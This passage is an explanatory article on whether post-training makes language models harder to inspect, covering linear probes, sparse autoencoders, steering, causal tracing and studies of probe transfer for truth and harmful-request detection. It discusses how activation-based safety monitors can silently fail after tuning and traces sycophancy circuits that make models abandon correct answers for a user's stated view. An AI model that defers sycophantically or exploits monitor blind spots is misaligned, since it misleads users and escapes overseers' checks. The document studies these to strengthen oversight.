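# Does instruction tuning make language models harder to inspect from the inside?

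## What is inspected inside a model, and what does instruction tuning do to it?

A large language model is a neural network that produces text by predicting one token, a word or part of a word, after another. Developers first train it on a very large collection of text, which produces a base model that continues whatever text it receives. Further stages of training, together called post-training, turn the base model into a chat model that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. Interpretability researchers record the numbers that the network computes while producing an answer, and try to work out from them what information the model holds and what drives its behaviour. Because people use chat models, it matters whether post-training makes these methods work less well.

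### From base model to chat model

Most developers publish only a base model and a finished chat model. The Allen Institute for AI also releases the intermediate versions, or checkpoints, which makes its Olmo 3 a good model to follow. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the training of the version with seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers, or weights, of the network). Pretraining used 5.93 trillion tokens of web pages, academic papers and code. Another 100 billion tokens of selected text followed, with extra mathematics and programming, and then 50 billion tokens that included many long documents. All three stages trained the model to make the actual next token more probable. The developers deliberately put instruction data and worked reasoning into the 100-billion-token stage, so this "base" model had already been trained on questions and answers before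 post-training began, which matters for every comparison that starts from such a model.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the next-token objective and applies it to example answers. For Olmo 3 Instruct, the chat version, the examples covered 2.15 million prompts. The team started this stage from the SFT checkpoint of a sibling model, Olmo 3 Think, which writes out long reasoning before it answers, rather than from the base model. Any comparison between the Olmo 3 base model and the Instruct SFT checkpoint therefore includes the effects of two rounds of fine-tuning.

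Preference training comes next. Olmo 3 uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. The older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), trains a separate reward model on people's rankings, then trains the language model to score well on it. In much of the Olmo 3 data, the preferred answer came from a model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected answer from one with 0.6 billion, so "preferred" need not reflect anyone's taste.

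In the last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model writes its own answers and a program checks them, for instance by comparing a final number or running the code. Olmo 3 mixes in open-ended chat, where another language model does the grading. The scores that Ettinger and colleagues report show that the stages do different things:

| Olmo 3 7B Instruct after | Training signal | MATH (competition problems, % correct) | AlpacaEval 2 (% of answers a judge model prefers to a reference) |
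|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | example answers | 65.1 | 21.8 |
| DPO | about 260,000 prompts, each with a better and a worse answer | 79.6 | 43.3 |
| Reinforcement learning | checked or graded answers | 87.3 | 40.9 |

Researchers who have only the base and final models cannot tell which training stage caused a change inside the model. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists public models that allow stage-by-stage comparison, with versions from base through SFT and DPO to the final model for Tülu 3 8B, four sizes of OLMo 2, and Olmo 3. An Olmo 3 variant, RL-Zero, goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

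Post-training usually takes much less computation than pretraining. InstructGPT, an early chat-style model that OpenAI built on GPT-3, took 4.9 petaflop/s-days for SFT and 60 for RLHF, together less than 2 percent of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3 (Türkoğlu, 2026, *Large Language Models*). The share has grown since. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, post-training took about nine of 56 days, though much of that time went to repeated runs to find workable settings.

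### Activations and the tools that read them

A model computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every input token at every layer. Olmo 3 7B has 32 layers, and each activation holds 4,096 numbers, so a prompt of 100 tokens yields 3,200 vectors, or about 13 million numbers. Each layer adds its output to the vector it received, and this running sum is called the residual stream. A mechanism called attention lets the activation at one token draw on those at earlier tokens, but not later ones. Researchers often examine the activation at the last position because the model's next word depends on it, but they can also examine other positions, and the choice can change the result.

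The simplest tool is the **difference-in-means direction**. Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, used it to look for a trace of truth. They gave models true and false statements, such as sentences that place a city in the right or the wrong country, and recorded the activation h at the last token of each prompt. Then they subtracted one average from the other:

v = mean of h over true statements − mean of h over false statements

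The vector v points from "false" towards "true" in the model's activation space. The same method works for any contrast that a researcher can supply examples of. Du and colleagues also applied it to 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests to get a direction for refusal.

A **linear probe** turns a direction into a classifier. It takes an activation x and computes

score = w·x + b

where w is a vector of weights, w·x multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the products, and b shifts the result. A high score means "true", a low one "false". The weights can simply be the difference-in-means direction, which is what Du and colleagues used, or a fitting procedure such as logistic regression can choose them to separate labelled examples as well as possible. The test has to use examples that played no part in the fitting; with 4,096 weights to adjust, a probe can memorise a small set.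 Even a perfect score on fresh examples shows only that the information is there to extract. The model may make no use of it.

Researchers often grade probes by **AUC**, the chance that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one. Suppose three true statements score 2.0, 1.1 and 0.4, and three false ones score 0.9, 0.2 and −0.5. The true statement scores higher in eight of the nine true–false pairs (the exception is 0.4 against 0.9), so the AUC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5. A value well under 0.5 means the probe does separate true from false statements, but tends to score the false ones higher. AUC doesn't depend on the cut-off used to label statements. If 5 is added to all six scores, the AUC stays at 0.89, but a rule that calls everything above zero "true" now labels all six statements true and gets half of them wrong. A probe moved from one model to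 another can fail in this way, because its direction may still rank statements well when its threshold no longer fits.

Probes find only what somebody thought to look for. A **sparse autoencoder** (SAE) needs no labels. It is a second, small network that learns to rewrite each activation x as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary, often many times larger than the 4,096 dimensions it describes:

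f = ReLU(Ex + c), x̂ = Df + d

The matrix E and offset c turn the activation into a long list f of feature strengths, and ReLU sets every negative strength to zero. The columns of D are the dictionary, the features themselves, and x̂ is the rebuilt activation, with d as a constant offset. In the standard version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term penalizes poor reconstruction, the second penalizes using many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. Researchers then read the texts on which a feature is strongest and try to name it, for example "legal language" or "requests for medical advice". Only some features get a clear name, and whatever the sum fails to reconstruct stays unexplained. A related tool, the crosscoder, learns a single dictionary shared by two models.

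**Steering** writes to the activations instead of reading them:

h′ = h + αv

In steering, a researcher adds a direction v, scaled by α, to the model's activations as it runs and observes how the output changes. Du and colleagues added or subtracted the truth direction to push a model's verdict on a statement from "FALSE" to "TRUE" or back. They also removed a direction by subtracting the part of each activation that lies along it. Steering provides evidence that a direction affects behaviour, which a probe cannot. Because a large enough push in almost any direction will change the text, steering needs a control, usually a set of random vectors of the same length.

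### Four meanings of "harder to inspect"

Someone who reports that tuning made a model harder to inspect could have any of these in mind:

1. **An old tool stops working.** A probe, dictionary or steering vector fitted on the base model gives poor results on the chat model. The cure may be as cheap as fitting it again.
2. **A new tool works less well.** A probe fitted on the chat model itself, with the same data and care, still scores lower than its counterpart did on the base model.
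3. **The information is gone.** Nothing in the activations distinguishes the cases any more, so no tool could. This is hard to establish. A failed linear probe shows only that no single direction at that layer and position does the job.
4. **The model's words stop matching its internal states.** The activations carry one answer and the text gives another, or the written reasoning leaves out what actually determined the answer (researchers then call the reasoning unfaithful).

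These can differ within a single model. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, asked six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions whether German texts came from a person or an AI. For each text, he compared the probabilities the model gave to the two possible answer words. He also fitted probes at the tokens of the text and at the last position of the prompt, where the answer forms. Chat models normally receive their input in special formatting, which itself alters the activations, so the main comparison gave both versions the same plain prompt.

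The split is clearest in Google's Gemma 3 4B on segments of newspaper articles. At the last position, in the upper third of the network, probes carried over between the base and tuned versions performed close to chance. Probes fitted on the tuned version still separated the texts there, but less well than those fitted on the base model. At the tokens of the article itself, even carried-over probes lost little on average across the six models. A researcher who used only the old probe at the last position would therefore have wrongly concluded that tuning had erased the distinction. The model's own answers went from weakly right to weakly wrong, from about 0.63 to about 0.40 when converted to AUC.

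This result comes from one model on 103 segments from 14 articles, and the texts are private. Across all six families and three kinds of text, the answers became less sensitive to authorship in 14 of 18 comparisons, but sensitivity fell under all three of Laubrock's prompt wordings in only 8 of the 18, so the average decline is not a reliable guide to any particular case. Classifiers that used only word frequencies did as well as the probes or better, so a successful probe here shows that usable cues survive in the activations, not that the model has anything like a concept of AI authorship.

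### Two expectations about tuning

The worry about instruction tuning starts from what the training rewards. In SFT the loss is

−Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

the sum, over the tokens y of the example answer, of how improbable the model found each one given the prompt x and the tokens before it. Preference training compares the probabilities of whole answers, and RLVR scores answers that the model has written. None of these objectives contains a term for the activations. Training does alter them, since it adjusts weights throughout the network, but two networks that assign the same probabilities to every text get the same loss however differently they work inside. So the training might teach a model to produce acceptable answers and leave untouched whatever produced the unacceptable ones. Or it might rearrange the inside so that a familiar probe goes on giving a reassuring score after the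 score has lost its connection with behaviour. That second possibility is the nastier one, because a tool that fails visibly at least prompts someone to replace it.

Others expect tuning to be fairly harmless, or even to help. In 2023, Zhou and colleagues proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which is that a model acquires its knowledge in pretraining and post-training mainly teaches it a format and style of response. Laubrock cites evidence for this, including the finding that a suitable prompt or a few well-chosen examples can get a base model to reproduce much of a chat model's behaviour. If the hypothesis holds, tools that worked before tuning should mostly work after it. Even then, if tuning changes a model's answers without changing its internals, probes would still work, but the answers could mislead anyone who relies on them.

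A more hopeful view is that tuning organises what the base model already has and connects it to the output. Laubrock's study tested negated statements such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" on OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 8B, a Swiss open model. Probes recovered the truth of every statement from the base models, but the models' own answers were far worse, with AUCs of about 0.71 and 0.27. After SFT, those AUCs rose to 0.99 and almost 1. The models' internals also became easier to read. In both base models, a probe fitted on statements without negation sorted the negated ones backwards, as if the word "not" were missing. After SFT, the same kind of probe sorted them the right way round, weakly in OLMo 2 and almost perfectly in Apertus.

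The training data may explain why the same kind of training made one judgment worse and another better. Laubrock searched OLMo 2's SFT examples and found 2,685 requests to judge statements true or false, and none to judge whether a person or an AI had written a text. He then fine-tuned the OLMo 2 base model on a sample of those examples plus 1,994 correctly labelled authorship judgments of news articles. The AUC of the model's answers reached about 0.94 on the newspaper segments, against 0.48 when the added labels were random. On short chat messages, where different features mark text as AI-written, training on the correct labels lowered the AUC to 0.34.

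## How much do weights and activations change in post-training?

Weights and activations need to be measured separately, because a large change in a model's weights can leave most of its activations nearly unchanged, and a small change can alter exactly what an inspection tool reads.

### How far the weights move

The simplest measure treats all of a model's weights as one long vector θ and compares it before and after a training stage:

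relative change = ‖θ_after − θ_before‖ / ‖θ_before‖

*What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) computed this for released checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B and several other open models. It also measured a stage's leverage, which is how much the stage changes the next-token probabilities divided by how much random weight changes of the same length, from the same starting point, change them. A leverage of 1 means the trained change affects the outputs no more than a random one.

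| Training stage | Relative change in weights | Leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Stretches of pretraining (Olmo 3) | 37–38% | about 1 |
| SFT (Olmo 3) | 15–16% | 5.4–5.7 |
| Reinforcement learning straight from the base model (Olmo 3) | 0.06–0.15% | 388–1,508 |
| DPO (Olmo 3, Tülu 3, Zephyr) | roughly 0.01–0.1% | 378–22,570 |

DPO takes tiny steps in directions that matter a great deal to the outputs. SFT is probably still the bigger change overall. For small steps, the effect on the outputs grows with the square of the distance, and SFT on Olmo 3 went something like 150 times as far as DPO, or more. That is worth a factor of over 20,000, against a leverage for DPO that is only 600 to 1,100 times higher. (The arithmetic is rough, because 15 percent is not a small step.)

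In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked models to answer as particular kinds of people and measured how the answers shifted when one attribute of the person changed. In Olmo 3, SFT and DPO altered these shifts by similar amounts, but in different ways. Multiplying all the shifts present before each stage by a single factor accounted for 73 percent of DPO's changes but only 3 percent of SFT's. So DPO mostly strengthened or weakened existing effects together, while SFT changed them unevenly. The study measured answers, and activations may not follow the same pattern.

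The distance the weights move is also a poor measure of what a model has learned. In the experiments of *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026), DPO moved the weights of a small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, by 1.37 units, against 10.4 for SFT. A control run also moved them by 1.37 units, even though it swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a random half of the pairs, which left nothing consistent to learn. The properly trained models picked the preferred answer in 65 and 74 percent of new pairs, and the control in 51 percent. The gap between SFT and DPO is also much narrower here than in Olmo 3, so it depends heavily on the training recipe.

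### How many weights change

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, instead counted the weights that changed between public checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. They class DPO and other preference methods as reinforcement learning. Between 68.5 and 96 percent of the weights stayed the same to within 0.00001, compared with 6 to 15 percent after SFT.

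The updated weights were spread across nearly every weight matrix in every layer. The change to each matrix had almost full rank, so it can affect nearly every direction of the activations passing through. Researchers therefore can't pick out a block of layers that reinforcement learning left unchanged and rely on tools built for the earlier model there.

Mukherjee and colleagues attribute the sparsity mainly to the training data. When a model trains on text close to what it already writes, little needs to change. SFT on a model's own filtered answers left 91 percent of its weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar data left under 8 percent unchanged in the chat model Zephyr. The difference between SFT and reinforcement learning is partly due to whether the model trains on other people's text or its own.

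Rounding explains much of the rest. Models usually run in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that cannot record a change smaller than about 1/256 of the weight. A weight of 0.02 needs to move by about 0.00008 before its stored value changes, and one step of reinforcement learning typically moves it by about 0.000003. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that about 99 percent of weights receive a nonzero training signal at each step, but about 99 percent keep the same 16-bit value. The trainer keeps a more precise copy of the weights, where small changes can add up over many steps.

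In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) repeated the count with a test suited to this format and found 36 to 92 percent of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with 0.6 to 18.8 percent after SFT. Most of this sparsity disappeared when they raised the learning rate so that each step was large enough to survive rounding. Rounding does not fully explain the sparsity, though, because five reinforcement-learning runs from one model, with different data and algorithms, changed more of the same weights than chance would predict.

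Other counts differ sharply. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) reports that about 98 percent of weights changed in every tuned variant of Qwen3-14B in the study, including one trained by reinforcement learning. Zhu and colleagues list a reinforcement-learning version of the same base model with 68 percent of weights unchanged. The figure of 5 to 30 percent is best read as a count of the changes visible under one tolerance. The ranking of the methods by distance is better supported.

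### How similar the activations stay

To compare activations, researchers often use **centered kernel alignment** (CKA). They run the same texts through the base and tuned models and measure, within each model, how similar the activations are for every pair of texts. CKA then scores how well the two sets of similarities match, with 1 for a perfect match. Because it compares only these similarities, CKA would stay at 1 if tuning rotated the whole activation space or shifted every activation by the same vector, even though either change could make a probe trained on the base model fail on the tuned one.

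By this measure, reinforcement learning hardly changes a model's activations. In *PRISM* (2026), models before and after reinforcement learning scored above 0.998 at every layer, in three model families and on three kinds of text. But the study averaged activations over all the tokens of a text, so a change confined to the last token, where the answer forms, would barely affect the score.

SFT has a larger effect, at least in places. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports CKA similarity above 0.98 between the base and SFT versions of OLMo 2 32B up to layer 56, after which they diverge. *RL's Razor* (2025) compares models trained to similar accuracy on a new task with either reinforcement learning or SFT. Their similarity to the starting model was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after SFT. These scores are not directly comparable with the 0.98, because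 *RL's Razor* used different models, a different task and a stricter variant of CKA that considers only each text's nearest neighbours.

### Tracing where a model holds a fact

High overall similarity could still hide a change in how the model handles a particular kind of information. Du and colleagues tested this for facts with a method called causal tracing. It takes three runs of the same model:

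1. The model reads a true statement, such as "The city of Paris is in France", and the researchers record its activation at every layer and token.
2. It reads a false statement that differs only in the subject, "The city of Seattle is in France", and they record those activations too.
3. It reads the false statement again, but this time they overwrite one activation with its counterpart from the true run, and see whether the verdict moves from "FALSE" towards "TRUE".

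They measure the effect as

log [P("TRUE") / P("FALSE")]

and repeat the third run for every combination of layer and token. A high value means that the overwritten activation carried information that the verdict depends on. Averaging over many pairs of statements gives a map of the places that matter, which turned out to be the subject, the object and the last token.

Du and colleagues compared the base Llama-3.1-8B model's map with those of an SFT version and the Instruct model on seven sets of statements. The correlations ranged from about 0.98 to 0.998. Results for Mistral 7B were similar, except that the correlation was −0.08 for an SFT model tested on negated Spanish translations. That model tended to answer "TRUE" even to the false statements, so there was little to trace.

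These correlations slightly overstate how similar the maps are. Du and colleagues set every value in the lower half of the range to zero before comparing the maps, so places with low values in both maps count as exact matches. On some datasets, the largest difference at a single point was 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The evidence is good that the important places stay the same, but weaker on how much each one contributes.

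A base model and its tuned version can store a fact in the same place but encode it differently. Du and colleagues tested for this by patching activations from each model into the other. Base activations nearly always restored the "TRUE" verdict in the tuned model, but tuned activations often failed to do so in the base model. The researchers' explanation is that tuning keeps the old way of representing a fact and adds new ones that the base model cannot use.

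If that is right, a tool fitted on the base model has a fair chance of working on facts in the chat model, but it may miss what tuning added. The experiment covers short statements with clear answers. Du and colleagues present the cross-model results as heat maps and don't give a success rate to quantify "nearly always".

### Familiar components with stronger effects

Tuning can also change how strongly a component acts without moving its function to another part of the model. Each attention layer consists of several attention heads, which carry information from one token to another. Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, looked for the heads that make a model give up a correct answer when the user states a wrong one. They ran Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on multiple-choice science questions with and without the user's wrong answer,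 then copied the output of one head at a time from the run without it into the run with it. If this pushed the model back towards the right answer, the head had contributed to the error.

Two groups of heads stood out. Those in the first 17 layers carry the user's opinion, and those in later layers fetch whichever answer the model then gives. Chen and colleagues repeated the search in the base model. Seven of the ten strongest early heads and nine of the ten strongest late heads were the same in both models. The late heads had almost identical effects before and after tuning (0.117 and 0.118, where 1 would mean that a single head accounts for the whole shift). The average effect of the early heads rose from 0.051 in the base model to 0.116 in the tuned one.

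So the mechanism for deferring to a stated opinion existed before post-training, and post-training strengthened it without changing answer retrieval. "More than twice as strong" probably overstates the difference, because it describes the ten heads chosen for being strongest in the tuned model, and heads chosen that way will tend to look weaker in any other model. Across all the early heads, a head's effect in the tuned model rose by 1.33 for each unit of its effect in the base model. Some of the increase may also come from chat formatting, which was used for the tuned model's questions and which the base model lacks.

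Earlier work had suggested the same. In *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms*, Prakash, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2024) studied how Llama-7B keeps track of which object is in which box. They found 72 attention heads that together matched the full model's accuracy, then switched off all the other heads in three fine-tuned versions. The same 72 heads recovered 97 percent of the accuracy of Vicuna, a version tuned on conversations, and 88 to 89 percent in two versions tuned on arithmetic. Random sets of heads recovered almost nothing. The arithmetic models had improved at the task, and their own circuits had grown to 175 heads, including nearly all of the original 72.

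Prakash and colleagues also copied activations from the tuned models into the base model, which improved its performance. Copying in this direction often failed for Du and colleagues, so the asymmetry they found with facts does not hold for everything a model does.

Jain, Kirk and Lubana (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, reached a more worrying version of the same conclusion in controlled experiments on synthetic tasks. Fine-tuning rarely changed what a model could do. It usually added a thin "wrapper" that made an ability seem changed or lost, and a few more training steps on a related task brought the ability back. Tools built before fine-tuning should therefore still detect an ability that no longer shows in the model's answers.

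### Online reinforcement learning and DPO

The number of changed weights suggests that DPO and other forms of reinforcement learning work alike. Their effects on the paths through a network look different. Zhang, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry*, treated each route from one component's output O to a later component's input H as an edge, and estimated its importance as

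importance ≈ −⟨∇L, O⟩

Here L is the model's loss on its own answer, and ∇L describes how L responds to small changes in H. The product estimates how much the loss would change if O no longer reached H, which avoids having to remove each edge in turn. Zhang and colleagues call the average size of these scores activation intensity. They also used entropy to measure how varied the scores are.

They compared four models of about 7 billion parameters with the SFT checkpoints each had started from, on mathematics questions that both versions answered correctly. Three had been trained with PPO or GRPO, online algorithms that train a model on answers it writes during training, and the fourth with DPO. On the longest excerpts of answers to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, intensity rose 13 percent in a GRPO model and 20 percent in the PPO model, and fell 1 percent in the DPO model. Entropy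 rose from 0.14 to 0.32 with GRPO and from 0.17 to 0.27 with PPO. With DPO, it rose slightly on GSM8K and mostly fell on a set of college problems.

Zhang and colleagues think that online training makes a model explore many routes to an answer and so strengthens paths that SFT had left weak, whereas DPO learns from a fairly fixed set of answer pairs. If they are right, an explanation that lists only the few strongest paths will cover less of the computation after online training. However, the comparison is weak evidence for a difference between methods, because only one model represents DPO, and it differs from the others in starting checkpoint and training data as well as algorithm. The results also don't cover conversation, where preference training has most of its effect.

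### Why a small change can still break a monitor

A monitor built on a linear probe reads one direction. If tuning changes an activation h by a vector δ, the monitor's score changes by

w·δ = ‖w‖ ‖δ‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the change and the direction w that the probe reads. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, a change in a random direction has a typical cosine of about 1/64, so the monitor hardly notices it. A change along w counts in full.

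Suppose activations have length 100, w has length 1, and tuning shifts every activation by 2 units, or 2 percent of its length. Suppose also that before tuning, true statements score +2 on average and false ones −2, with the cut-off at zero. A shift in a random direction changes the scores by about 0.03, but a shift directly against w lowers them by 2. The average true statement then scores zero, and the monitor misses about half of the true statements. Neither the AUC nor CKA changes, and resetting the cut-off restores the monitor's accuracy.

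In a worse case, true statements move down by 2 and false ones move up by 2. Each activation has changed by only 2 percent, but the two averages now coincide, so no cut-off can separate the groups. A different probe might still work if the groups differ along another direction.

Training need not change a model at random. Shiromani's leverage figures show that it changes models along directions that matter to their outputs, and these may include the directions people want to monitor. In Du and colleagues' Llama models, for example, the refusal direction differed sharply between the base and tuned versions, even though the maps of factual knowledge barely changed.

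*How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment* (2026) measures the distance between the average activations for the two sides of a concept, before and after training. SFT shrank that distance for several alignment-related concepts, while RLVR largely preserved it. Across the trained checkpoints, changes in the directions between these averages correlated strongly with changes in behaviour. *Rewriting or Reweighting?* (2026) also finds that SFT moves behaviour-related structures farther from the base model than reinforcement learning does, and that reinforcement learning started from an SFT checkpoint mostly leaves them near where SFT put them. SFT may therefore account for most of the distance between a base model and a chat model trained with SFT and then reinforcement learning.

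## Do linear probes for truth and harm still work after tuning?

Running the base model's probe unchanged on the chat model shows whether the probe still works after post-training. To find out whether the chat model is easier or harder to read than the base model, researchers can fit a new probe on it with the same examples. The transferred probe can fail even when the new probe works better than the original did on the base model.

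### Truth in Llama and Mistral

Du and colleagues ran both tests for truth on Llama-3.1-8B. They used six sets of 164 to 1,496 short statements each, covering the countries cities are in, the meanings of Spanish words, where inventors lived, the classes animals belong to, the symbols of chemical elements, and assorted scientific facts. Each time, they computed the difference-in-means direction from five sets and used it to classify the statements in the sixth, so the probe was always tested on a topic it had not been fitted on. They took the activations at the last token of each statement from layer 12, which they chose based on causal tracing. The table gives the percentage of statements each probe classified correctly.

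| Test set | Base probe on base model | SFT model's own probe | Base probe on SFT model | Instruct model's own probe | Base probe on Instruct model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 81.1 | 84.5 | 85.3 | 94.7 | 95.9 |
| Spanish words | 97.2 | 98.5 | 98.9 | 95.2 | 98.9 |
| Inventors | 92.7 | 92.0 | 93.1 | 88.7 | 92.2 |
| Animals | 97.2 | 96.0 | 95.6 | 98.8 | 96.5 |
| Elements | 92.0 | 94.9 | 97.0 | 96.2 | 95.1 |
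| Scientific facts | 77.1 | 77.6 | 77.7 | 82.5 | 80.9 |
| Average | 89.5 | 90.6 | 91.3 | 92.7 | 93.2 |

The base model's probe still worked on the Instruct model. Its accuracy was within four points of the Instruct model's own probe on every set, and higher on three. A probe from another model can do better because the difference-in-means procedure does not maximise accuracy, least of all on a new topic.

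The evidence that the Instruct model is easier to read is weaker. Its own probe beat the base model's on four sets and lost on two, and without the city statements the average gain shrinks from 3.1 points to 1.0. On sets of a few hundred statements, chance can produce differences of several points, and only the 14-point gain on the city statements is far outside that range.

The results for Mistral 7B were similar. The Instruct model's own probe did better than the base model's on five of the six sets, by 0.3 to 4.7 points, and worse on the inventors set. The transferred probe matched the Instruct model's own or beat it by up to 4.7 points. But Du and colleagues dropped the Mistral SFT model from this experiment because its performance was at the level of random guessing, and they don't make clear whether they mean the probe's performance or the model's. If they mean the probe's, they left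 out a tuned model on which truth probes fail, which would have been the most interesting model in the study.

Probes do not always transfer this well. When Laubrock moved authorship probes between the base and tuned versions of Gemma 3 4B, their performance fell close to chance at the last position of the prompt. Simple factual statements may be an easy case for transfer.

### Harmful requests in four model families

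The most detailed test of probes for harmful requests is Tsatsos (2026), *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. It studies four base models and two models derived from each. One is the developer's chat model, and the other is a reasoning model that the Chinese company DeepSeek made by distillation. Distillation here means SFT on about 800,000 examples curated with DeepSeek's larger model R1, with no reinforcement learning afterwards.

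Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest, a set of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts that share alarming vocabulary, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and the same question about a person. He averaged each prompt's activations over its last eight tokens and fitted a logistic regression. He divided the prompts into eight groups, each containing a type of safe prompt and its unsafe counterpart, and tested the probe on each group after fitting it on the other seven. He also used those seven groups to choose the layer. To test transfer, he applied the base model's probe to the successor at the same layer, with the same weights and the same scaling of the activations.

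He also measured how far tuning rotated the "safety direction", which runs from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one. The table lists the AUCs, averaged over the eight combinations, and the angle between the base model's direction and the successor's.

| Base model → successor | Base probe on base | Base probe on successor | Successor's own probe | Rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B → chat | 0.878 | 0.872 | 0.899 | 33.6° |
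| Qwen2.5-Math-7B → distilled | 0.878 | 0.875 | 0.881 | 34.9° |
| Llama-3.1-8B → chat | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.948 | 24.2° |
| Llama-3.1-8B → distilled | 0.908 | 0.897 | 0.930 | 35.1° |
| Qwen2.5-14B → chat | 0.899 | 0.926 | 0.951 | 17.4° |
| Qwen2.5-14B → distilled | 0.899 | 0.903 | 0.923 | 31.2° |
| Qwen2.5-32B → chat | 0.931 | 0.938 | 0.948 | 17.1° |
| Qwen2.5-32B → distilled | 0.931 | 0.942 | 0.958 | 30.5° |

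The transferred probes' scores changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. Small losses remain possible because the error margins for the distilled models reach down to −0.045. Even those margins are too narrow, because any two of the eight fits share most of their training prompts. A second test set, drawn from OR-Bench, makes a large loss unlikely. OR-Bench pairs toxic requests with benign ones that sound harmful. Scores on that set changed by between −0.015 and +0.053, and they rose for all four chat models.

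A preliminary run also included models trained from the base model by reinforcement learning alone. The base probe's AUC changed by at most 0.002, but this is weak evidence that probes are robust, because the activations had barely changed.

### Why a rotation of 24 degrees costs so little

It may seem odd that a direction can turn by 17 to 35 degrees while the probe carries on as before. The arithmetic for Llama's chat model shows why. Suppose the scores of safe and unsafe prompts form two bell curves of equal width σ, with their centres d′σ apart. Subtract the score of a random safe prompt from that of a random unsafe one. The result follows a bell curve too, with its centre at d′σ and a width of σ√2. The AUC is the chance that this difference is positive, so

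AUC = Φ(d′/√2), and therefore d′ = √2 · Φ⁻¹(AUC)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The number d′, called class separation, is easier to compare than AUC, which gets squeezed together as it approaches 1.

- The transferred probe has an AUC of 0.925, so d′ = √2 × 1.44 = 2.04.
- The chat model's own probe has an AUC of 0.948, so d′ = √2 × 1.63 = 2.30.
- The transferred probe therefore keeps 2.04/2.30, or about 0.89, of the separation that the chat model's own probe finds.

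Now suppose rotation were the only thing wrong with the old probe, and that the two classes formed round clouds of equal size. Measured along a direction that is off by an angle θ, the distance between the centres shrinks to cos θ of its full length, and the width of the clouds stays the same. The cosine of 24.2° is 0.91, which is close to 0.89. (The figures here use average AUCs. Tsatsos calculates the share separately for each of the eight test groups and then averages, which gives 0.90, with a margin of about 0.11 either way.)

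On the base model, the same probe had an AUC of 0.908, or a separation of 1.88. It separates the prompts better on the chat model, at 2.04. Tuning rotated the direction, so the old probe misses about a tenth of the separation available in the chat model, but that total is enough larger than the base model's to outweigh the loss.

The angle is a poor predictor of how well a probe transfers. In all four distilled models the direction turned by more than 30 degrees, yet the transferred probes kept 88 to 98 percent of the separation, 6 to 16 percentage points more than the cosine would suggest. One possible explanation is that part of the rotation is at right angles to the probe's weights, so it cannot affect the score. With four model families, this pattern is only suggestive. Tsatsos also checked 38 directions unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", and found that distillation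 turned them by comparable amounts, so the rotation was not specific to the safety direction.

A probe's AUC can stay stable after tuning while its false-positive rate rises. At the default cut-off of a 50 percent predicted chance of "unsafe", the base models' probes wrongly flagged 29 to 42 percent of the benign OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful. The same probes flagged 38 to 68 percent of them when applied to the distilled models. Resetting the cut-off requires some labelled prompts but does not require refitting the probe.

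### Are tuned models easier to probe for harm?

In all eight of Tsatsos's comparisons on XSTest, the successor's own probe scored 0.003 to 0.052 higher than the base model's probe had on the base model. On OR-Bench, it scored higher in six of the eight comparisons and lower for the two successors of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, by at most 0.012. The gains may arise because chat training includes teaching models to distinguish requests they should answer from requests they should decline, though the study didn't test this.

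The results in *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) show no such advantage. Wang and colleagues trained probes on ordinary instructions and one collection of harmful prompts, then tested them on a different collection, AdvBench. Every probe scored above 99 percent on data like its training set. On AdvBench, the probes caught 33.1 percent of harmful prompts in the base version of Gemma 3 4B and 34.2 percent in the chat version. After tuning, the share fell from 46.7 to 41.7 percent in Llama-3.1-8B and from 45.7 to 43.4 percent in Qwen2.5-14B. Wang and colleagues describe the tuned models as marginally better on new data, but of these three only Gemma improved.

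These numbers are the percentage of AdvBench prompts that fall on the correct side of a fixed cut-off. They are not AUCs, because AdvBench contains only harmful prompts. The five-point drop in Llama could come from a cut-off that no longer fits, a weaker signal, or both.

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, used probes that need no labels. Their method, contrast-consistent search, adds "Yes" and then "No" to a statement and looks for a direction that gives the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ with a small value of

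(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

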